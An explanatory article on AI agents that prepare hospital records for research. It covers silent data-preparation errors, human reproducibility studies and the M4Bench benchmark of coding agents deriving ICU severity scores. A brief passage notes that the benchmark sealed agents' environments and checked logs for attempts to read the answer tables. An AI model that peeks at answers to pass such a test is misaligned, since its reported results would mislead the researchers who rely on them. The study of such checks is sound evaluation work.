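# AI agents that prepare clinical data for medical research: where they fail and how their work can be checked

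## How clinical records become a table for analysis

Much medical research relies on electronic health records (EHRs), the data that hospitals store about their patients' care, including codes, measurements, prescriptions, notes and their timestamps. Statistical methods need these data in an analysis-ready table, with defined columns and one row for each patient or admission. Someone has to assemble that table from entries stored in different forms across several computer systems. AI agents now do some of this work. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until it judges the task done. Its mistakes, like those of people doing the same work, often trigger no error message and leave a table that looks correct.

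### What a hospital stores

The public database MIMIC-IV is a fair example of raw clinical records. It covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 ICU stays. Researchers can use it after they complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Its builders removed names and shifted dates, but *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that they did no data cleaning, so that the data would reflect a real clinical dataset.

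Diagnoses in the database come from billing. Trained coders read the signed notes and assign each admission up to 39 codes from the International Classification of Diseases. A code for kidney failure shows that the patient had it at some point during the admission, but not on which day. The codes are numbered, and Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, advise caution in reading this order as a ranking by importance, since a billing department has little reason to get the ranking right.

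Drugs appear in the records at least twice, once when a doctor orders them and again when a nurse gives them. The nurses' records depend on a barcode system that the hospital introduced between 2014 and 2016, so a study that covers earlier years must rely on orders for many of the drugs given on the wards. If a nurse gives 200 mg as two 100 mg tablets, the detailed barcode table gains three rows, one for the whole dose and one for each tablet, so a programmer who counts rows will record three doses instead of one.

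MIMIC's *labevents* table records two times for laboratory results, usually when staff took the specimen and when the result became available to them, which can be much later. The hospital's main system also copies many results into the separate system that the ICU uses for bedside charting, and the copies sometimes differ from the originals. MIMIC also has free-text notes, which consist of discharge summaries and radiology reports.

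### Why the same fact looks different elsewhere

A second public database, eICU, combines records from 208 American hospitals that used the same remote-monitoring service. It covers 200,859 stays in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Each hospital had its own names for laboratory tests, and the database maps these to 158 standard names. Only 152 of the hospitals have any data in the table of drug infusions, so an empty entry can mean that a patient received no infusion or that the hospital never sent the information.

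The usual remedy is a common data model, an agreed layout into which every hospital translates its records so that the same code can run everywhere. One widely used model, OMOP, is maintained by the research network OHDSI and requires hospitals to use shared vocabularies as well as a shared format. The translation is rarely complete. For example, two haemoglobin results in the database at Emory University in the US may still have different units, according to *Convention Adherence*, a page where the university tracks its departures from the OMOP rules.

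A common data model also does not change how people at each hospital choose their codes. In *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems*, Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared about 139,000 diabetes patients at two Kaiser Permanente organisations, one in Washington and one in Oregon. Both had already converted their data to the model that the US drug regulator uses for safety monitoring. The patients were similar in age, sex and chronic illness. Yet after adjustment for several patient characteristics, the two organisations used 13% of the 65,935 codes at significantly different rates, and for about a tenth of all codes the rates differed more than fivefold. The researchers suggest this could be because billing incentives reward more detailed coding or because staff treat two similar codes as interchangeable. HbA1c, a standard blood-sugar measure,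 was also missing for 42% of patients in Washington but only 5% in Oregon, partly because the Washington system does not capture tests that outside clinics order. A careless analyst could mistake any of these differences for a difference in patients' health.

### One value for three patients

Suppose a study needs each intensive care patient's highest creatinine in the first 24 hours. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a high value suggests that the kidneys are failing. Patient A has a result of 1.2 mg/dL at hour 3 and another of 2.4 mg/dL at hour 30. Patient B has a single result, 150 µmol/L at hour 5. Dividing by 88.4 converts it to about 1.70 mg/dL. Patient C has no test. The correct table is shown below, followed by the results of several wrong choices.

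| Preparation | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | What the choice needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2 | 1.70 | empty | |
| Only patients with a test enter the study | 1.2 | 1.70 | no row | clinical knowledge |
| Units left as recorded | 1.2 | 150 | empty | both |
| Results in other units thrown away | 1.2 | empty | empty | both |
| Whole stay searched, not 24 hours | 2.4 | 1.70 | empty | programming skill |
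| Missing test entered as zero | 1.2 | 1.70 | 0 | clinical knowledge |
| One row per test, whole stay | two rows: 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.70 | no row | programming skill |

The code runs to the end in every case. Most of these mistakes are silent errors, which let the code finish but produce a plausible, wrong result. A clinician who checked the values would question only the 150 and the zero.

Preparing the table starts with defining the cohort, the set of patients, admissions or (in eye research) eyes that meet a study's inclusion and exclusion rules. Whether to include a patient who has no creatinine result from the first day is a clinical question. Doctors test creatinine in nearly everyone in intensive care, so a patient without a result may have died within hours or come in for a night's observation. A rule that includes only tested patients removes both, and the finished table doesn't show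 that they were excluded.

The next step is to find the right entries, which requires both kinds of knowledge. MIMIC has no single code for creatinine. According to MIMIC's *d_labitems*, each combination of fluid, category and label has its own code, so a search for the word also returns creatinine in urine, where concentrations are usually far higher than in blood. PEDSnet's *Serum Creatinine, Lab Results*, a code list for kidney studies in children, avoids this problem because its makers searched for creatinine in serum, plasma or blood, then removed ratios and other fluids. Even a correct list can become outdated. Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV accidentally changed the codes for some laboratory tests, and version 3.1 changed them back, so a program that worked properly on one release could miss results on the next.

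Linking laboratory results to admissions is closer to pure programming, but some results have no admission number even though they fall within an admission. In version 2.1, matching on patient and time found about 1.2 million more results than matching on admission number. A simpler error can occur because the same table stores each result both as text and as a number. A program that takes the highest value from the text column will rank 9.8 above 10.2.

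Unit conversion is just arithmetic for patient B, but it gets harder when the unit is missing or wrong. Naliyatthaliyazchayil (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, examined 6.34 billion laboratory records of cancer patients held by the data company ConcertAI, the author's employer. Before correction, 73.1% had the correct unit and 7.3% had none. The first figure exaggerates the problem, because the study chose one preferred unit per test and counted harmless synonyms as failures. Some errors, though, are ambiguous. When a record gives g/dL for a test normally reported in mg/dL, the laboratory may have reported in grams, so the number needs multiplying by 1,000, or someone may have dropped the "m", so the number is already right. The study's method tries both and keeps whichever result falls in a plausible range, or the one closer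 to the typical value if both do. This is a sensible guess, but it will sometimes be wrong, particularly for patients with unusual values.

The phrase "first 24 hours" doesn't specify when the window starts. Suppose the hours above count from arrival at the hospital, and patient A reached the ICU at hour 10. A window that starts at ICU arrival then runs from hour 10 to hour 34, so it excludes the 1.2 and includes the 2.4. Even experienced users of the same data follow different conventions. The community script *blood gas first day*, for instance, starts its window six hours before ICU admission and ends it 24 hours after admission. The choice between the two laboratory times also matters. If staff draw blood at hour 23 and the result arrives at hour 25, a study describing how sick patients were should probably count the result, but a model meant to predict at hour 24 must not use it. Using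 information that wasn't yet available at the time of prediction is known as leakage.

An empty cell for C is correct, but it doesn't show whether the test was never done or was done without its result being recorded. In OMOP, a measurement row without a result means the latter, according to HL7's *StructureDefinition Measurement definitions*. Duplicate values don't affect a maximum if the copies agree, but they distort an average or a count. If the copies disagree, someone has to know which to trust. For MIMIC, it is the value in the laboratory table, according to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, but a programmer can't work that out from the numbers.

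A derived variable is a value computed from several raw entries by a rule. When a prediction model uses one, it is called a feature. The highest creatinine is a very simple example. A more typical one is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 points. On creatinine alone, patient A earns 1 point with the correct value and 2 with the later one. Patient B earns 1 point at 1.70 mg/dL. If B's 150 is not converted to mg/dL, it earns 4, the maximum, and the one glaring error in the table becomes hard to see because 4 is an ordinary score. Patient C may well earn 0. For *M4Bench*, a test of agents on derivations of this kind (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed widely used public code and pointed out that it scores a missing organ component as zero, the same as a healthy organ.

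Last, each row of the table must stand for the same kind of unit: a patient, an admission or an hour. Someone who leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward and later returns has two ICU stays in MIMIC-IV. The second may be a planned return after surgery or an unexpected relapse. Johnson and colleagues found no reliable way to tell these apart and left the decision to the investigator. The 94,458 stays belong to 65,366 people, so a table with one row per stay has about 29,000 more rows than a table with one row per person. Treating those rows as separate people overstates the evidence. Deciding whether a return counts as a new illness requires medical knowledge as well as the programming needed to group the rows, and competent human teams settle such points differently.

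### What the agent does, and why it writes code

An agent given the creatinine request and access to a database typically begins by listing the tables and their columns. It searches the dictionary of laboratory tests, looks at a few rows to see which units are used, and writes a query. If the query fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. If it succeeds, the agent may check the number of rows or the range of values before saving the table. The agent makes all the choices described above, whether or not anyone has told it how.

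The agent writes code because reading the data directly is impractical. The bedside chart in MIMIC-IV has 313,645,063 rows, far more text than a language model can take in at once, and language models have made mistakes even with tables that fit on half a page. Code also gives the same answer every time and leaves a script that another person can inspect.

Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine language models count and filter rows in clinical tables in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (PLOS Digital Health). They drew random tables from 50,000 emergency-department visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The tables had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, with 50 tables for each of 25 size combinations. In the counting task, the models counted the rows that met one condition. In the filtering task, they counted the rows that met several conditions,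 at least one of them an exclusion. Each model received the table as text and answered directly. Models without built-in reasoning also answered after a prompt to reason step by step. In a separate test, with 50 runs per model, the models wrote Python code for the filtering task and the researchers ran it. The experiment used 32,950 queries in total.

For four of the models, the filtering results were as follows.

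| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 77.4% | nearly perfect |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 85.8% | 98% of outputs in an invalid format |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.2% | 73.1% | nearly perfect |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.9% | 35.8% | nearly perfect |

Accuracy fell sharply as tables gained rows, but much less as they gained columns. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the larger ones, and the small Qwen model fell from roughly 80% to below 20%. This pattern suggests that the models mostly understood the question but lost track while tallying, which is the step that code takes over. The small Qwen model is the strongest evidence for this, because it could barely filter a table by reading it but wrote code that filtered almost without error.

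Asking the models to write code caused other failures. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the four at filtering by reasoning, almost never returned its code in the requested format. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning returned invalid output in 34% to 50% of the coding runs. Researchers would not mistake output that doesn't run for a finding, so these failures waste time but do little other harm.

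The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. They were also not full agents, because they had no database to explore and could not see the result of their code and try again. Retrying would probably have fixed many of the format errors. In another respect the test was easier than real preparation, because Klang and colleagues excluded every record with missing data and stated every condition in the question, so no model had to decide what to do about a patient C. An agent working on a hospital database has to make those decisions, and a list of tables and columns is little help with them. Ill and colleagues point out that to compute a SOFA score, an agent has to know how a particular release of the database encodes the drugs that raise blood pressure, and how a ventilator changes the score for breathing.

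## Errors and disagreement when people prepare the data

People who prepare clinical data make silent errors too, and they often disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. The usual test of an agent compares its output with a reference implementation, which is existing code or analysis that someone has decided to treat as correct. If competent people can't match the reference either, we can't conclude much about the agent from a mismatch.

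### Nine readings of one published method

In September 2021 OHDSI divided 54 volunteers into nine teams and asked each team to rebuild the cohort of the same published study from its description. The study, published earlier that year by Yasser Albogami and colleagues, covered patients with type 2 diabetes and chronic lower respiratory disease, a group of lung conditions that includes asthma. Patients who started a GLP-1 drug for their diabetes were hospitalized for lung disease at about half the rate of those who started another type of diabetes drug. Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible variability*, chose this study partly because it described its methods so fully, with diagnosis codes, a flow chart of patient selection and a timeline.

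The organisers also removed much of the usual difficulty. Every team included an epidemiologist or clinician and someone who knew the data and software well. All nine teams received the same lists of drug and diagnosis codes, so they only had to work out the logic that connected them. Albogami helped to write a master version with ten inclusion and exclusion criteria. The researchers ran the master and the nine teams' versions on one database of American insurance claims, where the master selected 6,196 of the 570,664 people who had started a GLP-1 drug.

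The teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients. The researchers measured each cohort's overlap with the master by dividing the number of patients in both by the number in either. Overlap ranged from 0% to 35.4%, with a median of 9.4%. Two cohorts of equal size with 9.4% overlap share about one patient in six. The low overlap is partly due to size, since the largest cohort could not have scored above 9.7% even if it contained every patient in the master. But the teams had also selected different kinds of patients. Most cohorts differed noticeably from the master on at least five baseline characteristics, with especially large gaps for asthma and earlier use of the diabetes drug metformin. The age distributions were similar, so comparing ages alone would not have revealed the problem.

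On average, a team matched the master on four of the ten criteria. All nine teams matched it on the minimum age and on requiring a year of earlier records, eight on which other diseases to exclude, and five on earlier insulin use. On each of the other six criteria, most or all of the teams differed from it.

One of those six required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with T2D and CLRD" (type 2 diabetes and chronic lower respiratory disease) in the year before the first GLP-1 prescription, based on diagnoses or dispensed medication. The teams coded this requirement in four different ways.

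| Version | Lung drug but no lung diagnosis | Both diseases at the same visit | Day of first GLP-1 prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | not enough | not required | counts |
| A | enough | not required | does not count |
| B | enough if tied to one hospital stay or two clinic visits | not required | does not count |
| C | as in B | not required | counts |
| D | as in B | required | does not count |

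Each version is a fair reading of the sentence. The choice matters because lung disease was by far the most selective criterion, and only 7.8% of the people who had started a GLP-1 drug met it.

The master departs from the article's wording in two ways. It counts the day of the first prescription, although the article specified the year "before" it, and it accepts a single diabetes diagnosis, although the sentence sets the same requirement for both diseases. A team that followed the wording more closely than the master was still marked as deviating. Ostropolets and colleagues also reverse the numbers when they summarise the rule, asking for one outpatient or two inpatient encounters.

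Teams also interpreted "add-on therapy" differently. The study included only people who added a GLP-1 drug to an existing diabetes treatment. Some teams looked for another diabetes drug on the day the GLP-1 drug was added, some for a course of treatment that began earlier and continued past that day, and others for a prescription with a typical number of days' supply.

The experiment covered one study, and the teams had only eight hours. With more time they might have made fewer mistakes, but they still could not have known which reading Albogami intended without more information, such as the original code. Conover, Albogami and colleagues (2025), in *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, repeated the study with that code available and found a number of GLP-1 users within about 4% of the original 4,150. However, they found 6.9 hospital admissions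 per 1,000 person-years among these users, compared with 11.0 in the original, and could not explain the difference. The estimated benefit of the drugs was still similar.

A randomised experiment gives a better measure of how much the code helps. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce a social science result about immigration and policy preferences. Some teams received the original code and others only a description. With the code, 95.7% of the results had the same sign and fell on the same side of the significance threshold as the original, compared with 89.3% without it. The results matched to two decimal places 76.9% of the time with the code and 48.1% without it. Some of the failures came from differences in procedure and others from mistakes.

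### A trial with its groups swapped

In December 2018 *JAMA* published a randomised trial of a three-month programme for people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The programme taught patients to manage their illness and supported them after they went home. The trial enrolled 240 patients at a Baltimore hospital, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Patients in the programme appeared to need about half as much hospital and emergency care for COPD as those who received usual care. Ten months later the researchers retracted the article because they had mistaken each group for the other.

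Aboumatar and colleagues (2019), in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error*, traced the mistake to a file that prepared the data for analysis. The trial's records labelled the groups 1 and 2. The file was supposed to convert these to 0 and 1, a common format for statistical models, but it swapped the two groups' numbers.

| Result at six months | Published in 2018 | Corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
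| COPD admissions and emergency visits per patient, programme | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| COPD admissions and emergency visits per patient, usual care | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Difference in quality-of-life score (negative favours the programme) | −6.69 (P = 0.04) | +5.18 (P = 0.11) |

Correcting the swapped labels alone would have changed −6.69 to +6.69 and made the programme look harmful to quality of life as well. The rest of the change came from a second error, which the team found when it repeated all the data preparation. Someone had assigned the worst possible score, 100, to patients with missing scores who died after the six-month endpoint. Those patients were alive at six months, so their scores should have stayed missing.

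The data analyst had run some test programs, but the output showed a variable called "arm" without the names of the groups, so a reader could not tell which group was which. Aboumatar and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the error. They reported it to their university and to *JAMA*, and two biostatisticians reprogrammed the analysis and confirmed the reversal.

Checks on the finished table alone would almost certainly have missed the swap, because it leaves the number of rows, the missing values and the range of every column unchanged. The reliable check is to compare the table with the trial's original list of assignments. The Johns Hopkins Biostatistics Center now requires this at the beginning and end of every trial analysis program, and a second analyst has to review the match. The error may also have been harder to notice because the result matched what most readers would expect,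 that a support programme keeps patients out of hospital. When the corrected figures showed the opposite, the researchers looked for an explanation in subgroups of patients.

Groenewegen, Boerma and colleagues (2022) made a similar error in *Task shifting from general practitioners to practice assistants and nurses*, a survey of family doctors in 34 countries. They meant to recode the answer "not applicable (no nurse in my practice)" as "no", but recoded it as "yes". Co-authors, their institute's internal reviewers and the journal's reviewers all missed the error, which came to light after a reader asked a question.

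It is hard to know how common such errors are. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed 884 retraction notices and found that 28% described problems with preparing or analysing data. But notices cover only the errors that someone found and considered serious enough for a retraction. Better figures exist for the narrower task of copying values out of medical records by hand. A pooled analysis, *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, found that this method had the highest and most variable error rates of those it compared. The worst quarter of the published rates ran from 904 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields (roughly 9% to 28%), which is too high to be a good standard for agents.

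### 150 studies rebuilt from their descriptions

For *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (2022), Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues spent three years trying to reproduce 150 published studies of drugs and other medical products. They used the same databases as the original researchers, three of American insurance claims and one of British primary care records. Before each attempt, a team member blacked out the results in the article so that the others could not adjust their work to match them. When an article left out a detail, the team used a standard assumption or its best interpretation.

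Most of the reproduced results were close to the originals. In the 118 studies that compared treatments, the median ratio of the original effect estimate to the reproduced one was 1.0. Half of the ratios lay between 0.9 and 1.1, and the full range was 0.3 to 2.1. The two estimates were in the same direction in 82% of the studies. In 16%, however, one had a p-value of 0.01 or less and the other had a p-value above 0.05, so a reader who relied on statistical significance could have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

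The nine-team experiment by Ostropolets and colleagues compared lists of patients and never calculated the drug's effect, so its much poorer agreement can't be compared directly with this result. In 21% of Wang and colleagues' reproductions, the cohort was less than half or more than twice as large as the original, yet the effect estimates matched about equally well whether the cohort sizes were close or far apart. A likely reason is that these estimates compare two groups selected by the same rules, so a misread rule can change both groups in much the same way and leave the ratio between them almost unchanged. An agent could therefore reproduce a published effect from the wrong patients, which makes a matching estimate weak evidence that the prepared data are correct.

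The researchers also checked how completely 250 articles, including these 150, described their methods. Only three gave enough detail in every major category to avoid assumptions. Most (89%) stated the rule for when a patient entered the study, but no more than 55% explained how they calculated the length of a drug treatment. Suppose a patient collects a 30-day supply and returns for another on day 25. An analyst can end the treatment on day 55, or add the five leftover days and end it on day 60. In either case, the analyst may then allow extra time for missed doses. Each choice changes which later events count as happening during treatment.

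Four of the reproductions show how such gaps affect the results. One COPD study required more than one confirming test, but the paper did not make clear whether the tests had to come before or after the diagnosis. This and other ambiguities led to a 26% difference in cohort size. In a breast cancer study, 97% of patients had a score of zero for other illnesses, but only 12% did in the reproduction. The standard score counts cancer as an illness, and the study had used a modified version without describing the changes. When Wang and colleagues removed cancer from the score, the reproduction's figure rose to only 74%.

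The third case was a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat. The paper stated that an outcome was counted only when it was the main diagnosis at discharge, but it cited a method that accepts the diagnosis in any position. Neither rule reproduced the original hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups. The original was 0.6 times the reproduced value under the first rule and 1.4 times under the second. In the fourth case, a study of sedatives, the company that supplied the records had since added older, sicker patients and more deaths to past years. An analyst who followed the original method perfectly would still have obtained a higher death rate.

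Wang and colleagues examined the ten most extreme mismatches and attributed them to incomplete descriptions, contradictions within articles and unreported data versions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much each omission contributed. Across all the comparative studies, they found little evidence that clear reporting of any single detail was associated with a closer match. The team also sent questions to the original authors. Just over half replied, and about a third of those who did gave clear help or accepted the team's assumptions.

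### Disagreement and shared mistakes

An agent whose result differs from a published one may have made a mistake, but it may also have chosen another reasonable reading, used a newer release of the data or avoided an error in the original. An agent that prepared the COPD trial's data correctly in early 2019 would have contradicted the *JAMA* article and failed any test that used the article as its answer key. Agreement can also mislead, since Wang and colleagues closely reproduced some studies with flawed methods by repeating the flaws. Both cautions apply to experiments in which agents reproduce published medical studies. A fairer test starts with a written specification of the sources, units, time windows and treatment of missing values and ties. A departure from the specification is an error. Where the specification leaves a choice open, it is better to compare the agent's answer with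 the range of answers that competent people give.

Analysts who test the same hypothesis on the same data can get widely different results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested one social science hypothesis. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive, and the researchers' expertise did not explain the differences. Readers who see such disagreement can at least tell that the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

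Repeated runs of a single AI model may give no such warning. Suppose that one team in ten would misread a certain rule. If nine teams work independently, the chance that most of them misread it is about 1 in 1,100. Now suppose that one model in ten would always misread the rule because of its training. Nine runs of a randomly chosen model then have a one in ten chance of all being wrong, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Repeated agent runs on eye-treatment data from Moorfields, a London hospital, did produce identical errors.

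Several experiments outside medicine also suggest that agents choose from a narrower range of methods than people do. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents running two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, studied the same stock market data. All 150 fitted the same basic type of trend, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents picked one type of statistic and every Opus agent picked another. The agents did disagree on some points, such as how to measure trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year.

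*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with human teams on a social science question. It found 32 decisions that appeared in the human analyses but in neither agent's. Six of them concerned which Eastern European countries to include, a choice much like selecting a cohort. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared human and agent analyses of whether footballers with darker skin receive more red cards. Similar shares of the human and agent analyses (76% and 86%) concluded that they do. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, the agents' conclusions clustered around 40 and 70, while the human ones were spread more evenly.

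These experiments mostly concern the choice of statistical method, so they are only indirect evidence about preparing hospital records. They also don't show that the agents' favoured choices were wrong. But they give good reason not to count 100 runs of one model as 100 independent analyses. The split between Sonnet and Opus suggests that using different models helps somewhat, although different models can share habits too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers varied both the model and the prompt's wording to produce a range of analyses. They warn that when defensible analyses are so easy to produce, someone can run many and report only the one they like.

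## Deriving severity scores and diagnoses from intensive-care records

Intensive-care studies depend on derived variables such as severity scores, stages of kidney injury and research definitions of sepsis. M4Bench, by Ill and colleagues, tests AI agents on 28 such derivations, 26 on MIMIC-IV and two on eICU, grouped into 15 families. Each output is compared with a reference implementation, usually public code that critical-care researchers share. The benchmark measures whether an agent can reproduce one specified version of a variable, and how much written instructions help.

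### The rules behind a SOFA score

SOFA has a published table of thresholds for six organ systems, and most of the measurements are easy to find in MIMIC-IV. Computing the score also requires rules beyond the table. *SOFA Score Calculation*, an instruction file in M4, the open-source toolkit that contains M4Bench, lists the main ones.

The lung score uses the ratio of the oxygen pressure in arterial blood to the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A ratio between 100 and 200 scores 3 points if the patient has respiratory support and 2 points otherwise. The original SOFA paper doesn't define respiratory support. M4 counts only invasive ventilation, through a tube in the windpipe, so a patient with a ratio of 150 who breathes through a pressurised mask gets 2 points. A team that counts masks as support would give the same patient 3 points.

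The score for circulation depends on the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. For noradrenaline, a dose of up to 0.1 scores 3 points and a higher dose scores 4. If a pump delivers 8 micrograms a minute, the dose is 0.1 for a patient who weighs 80 kg, which scores 3, but about 0.107 for one who weighs 75 kg, which scores 4. Weights in intensive care are often estimates, so the score can depend on which recorded weight is used.

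The brain score uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). A deeply sedated patient may have a recorded value of 3 because of the drugs, and that value would score the maximum of 4 points. Under M4, the agent should instead use a value from before sedation or assume a normal 15, which scores no points.

Other careful teams make different choices on these points. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for four ICUs at the Karolinska University Hospitals in Stockholm. The program carries forward the last coma score from before sedation and accepts a new one only 24 hours after sedation ends, while M4 also allows a score of 15 to be assumed. It takes the worst value of each calendar day, whereas M4 uses a rolling 24-hour window. It also removes venous blood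 samples that staff had mislabelled as arterial, because venous blood contains less oxygen and would make the lungs look worse.

The program's agreement with specialist doctors was 0.99, where 1 is perfect, on 250 patient-days with enough data for a full score. Agreement between two specialists who scored the same records independently was 0.98. They had practised together on ten cases and followed the same published recommendations as the program. People and software can evidently reproduce SOFA almost exactly once they share the rules. Karolinska's scores would still differ from M4's for some patients, however.

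Sources also differ on how to score missing measurements. *MGP-AttTCN*, a paper on predicting sepsis, gives an organ zero points when its measurements are missing, as the public MIMIC code does. The earlier work on which it built gave no total if any organ's measurements were missing. M4 keeps the zero but advises that it is statistically better to treat the value as missing and estimate it properly.

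### One antibiotic order and three cultures

Sepsis researchers also need to know when doctors suspected an infection. Hospitals rarely record this directly, so researchers infer it from an antibiotic order and a culture (a sample in which the laboratory tries to grow microbes). In M4Bench, an antibiotic order counts as a suspected infection if staff took a culture within the 72 hours before the drug's start or the 24 hours after it.

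To apply this definition to MIMIC-IV, an agent has to take antibiotics from the prescription orders, leaving out creams, eye drops and ear drops. It takes cultures from the microbiology table and counts one as positive if the laboratory reported an organism. For cultures with a date but no time, the window runs from three calendar days before the antibiotic to one day after, so it can include a culture taken slightly more than 72 hours before the antibiotic. If several cultures qualify, the agent gives priority to those taken before the antibiotic and uses the earliest of these.

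Suppose a patient starts an antibiotic at noon on Wednesday. Staff took a urine culture at 8:00 on Monday, a blood culture at 20:00 on Tuesday and a sputum culture at 15:00 on Wednesday. Only the blood culture grew an organism. All three cultures fall within the window, so the output depends on which one the agent chooses.

| Culture chosen | Suspected infection | Positive culture | Specimen |
|---|---|---|---|
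| Earliest before the antibiotic (reference) | yes | no | urine |
| Last before the antibiotic | yes | yes | blood |
| Closest in time | yes | no | sputum |

A doctor could defend any of these three choices, but an agent that picks the blood culture, arguably the most informative, matches the reference on one of three columns.

The finished table has 949,901 rows, one for each antibiotic order. Its row identifiers number each patient's orders by start time, which creates another source of error. If an agent wrongly includes eye drops as a patient's first antibiotic, the number of every later order goes up by one. The scoring then counts only one extra row for this patient but compares all the later rows with the wrong orders.

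### How M4Bench scores an agent

Each agent received a task description and a copy of the database without the answers. In 11 "standard" tasks, the copy included some intermediate tables, such as a list of antibiotics. In the other 17 "raw" tasks, the agent had to rebuild the variable from source tables. The researchers ran the agents in sealed environments and checked their logs for attempts to read the answers.

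In half of the main runs, the agent also received a skill, which is a text file of instructions for one kind of task. It includes formulas, item codes, time windows, units, rules for missing values and warnings about special cases. The skills in the main test contained no runnable code or answers, and two clinicians reviewed each one. According to M4's *Agent Skills*, a coding assistant loads a skill automatically when a request calls for it, so a researcher who asks only for SOFA scores may never learn that the skill treats organs with missing data as healthy.

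M4Bench scores each column as follows:

column score = matching values ÷ (reference rows + extra rows + duplicate rows)

A value matches if it equals the reference value or falls within a small tolerance set for the task. A column's score is the number of matching values divided by the number of reference rows plus any extra rows the agent returned. If the reference has 100 rows and the agent returns 5 extra ones, a column with 81 matching values scores 81/105, or about 0.77. Missing rows also lower the score because they still count in the denominator. The score for the whole table is the average over its scored columns.

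This average can be higher than the accuracy of the variable a study uses. Suppose a SOFA table has scored columns for six organs and their total. If the agent gets the lung score wrong in 20% of rows and the other organ scores right, the total is also wrong in those rows. Five columns then score 1.0 and two score 0.8, so the average is 0.94 even though a fifth of the totals are wrong.

M4Bench therefore also counts strict passes. To pass, a run must return the required columns and rows, and every scored column must reach a minimum match rate, which ranges from 85% to 100% depending on the task. Ten of the 11 standard tasks require 100%, so a single wrong value among tens of thousands fails the run, though its output may still be useful for research. A separate measure, key F1, measures only whether the agent returned the right rows. It equals 1 when no rows are missing or extra.

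### Better values, but few complete matches

The main experiment used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the models GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5. Each model did every task five times with the skill and five times without, for 280 runs per condition. Ill and colleagues later repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and tried a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on eight of the tasks.

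| Model | Score without skill | Score with skill | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.639 | 0.802 | 26 of 28 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.767 | 0.876 | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.851 | 20 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.800 | 0.883 | 25 of 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.085 | 0.094 | 3 of 8 |

The average for the two Codex models rose from 0.703 to 0.839, but strict passes rose only from 13 to 25 of 280 runs. Key F1 barely changed, from 0.962 to 0.965, so the skills mostly corrected values in rows that the agents already returned. Of the 522 failed runs, 468 had enough of the right rows and failed only on the values.

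The Claude runs gave similar results. With skills, their average rose from 0.747 to 0.867, and their strict passes rose from 25 to 37 of 280. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers used two versions of Claude Code, in different proportions with and without skills. But on the 19 tasks where the recorded settings matched, the average gain was almost the same (0.119, compared with 0.120 overall).

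OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these failure rates may well be too high for current agents. Within each company's pair, the stronger model did better without a skill and gained less from one. But Opus 4.7 still gained 0.08 with a skill and GPT 5.5 gained 0.11, and a better model still can't determine which of several reasonable rules a research team wants.

### Which derivations improved

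The benefit varied enormously between tasks. The table shows the average gain from skills for a selection of them.

| Task | Codex gain | Claude gain |
|---|---|---|
| Urine output over rolling windows, raw | +0.471 | +0.480 |
| MELD (liver disease score), standard | +0.354 | +0.341 |
| Suspected infection, raw | +0.291 | +0.218 |
| Ventilation periods, standard | +0.246 | +0.177 |
| Baseline creatinine, raw | +0.180 | +0.283 |
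| Ventilation periods, raw | +0.051 | −0.044 |
| Sepsis-3 (sepsis definition), raw | +0.035 | +0.096 |
| SOFA, raw | +0.034 | +0.004 |
| Charlson index (chronic illness), raw | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| KDIGO (kidney injury stage), raw | −0.040 | +0.001 |

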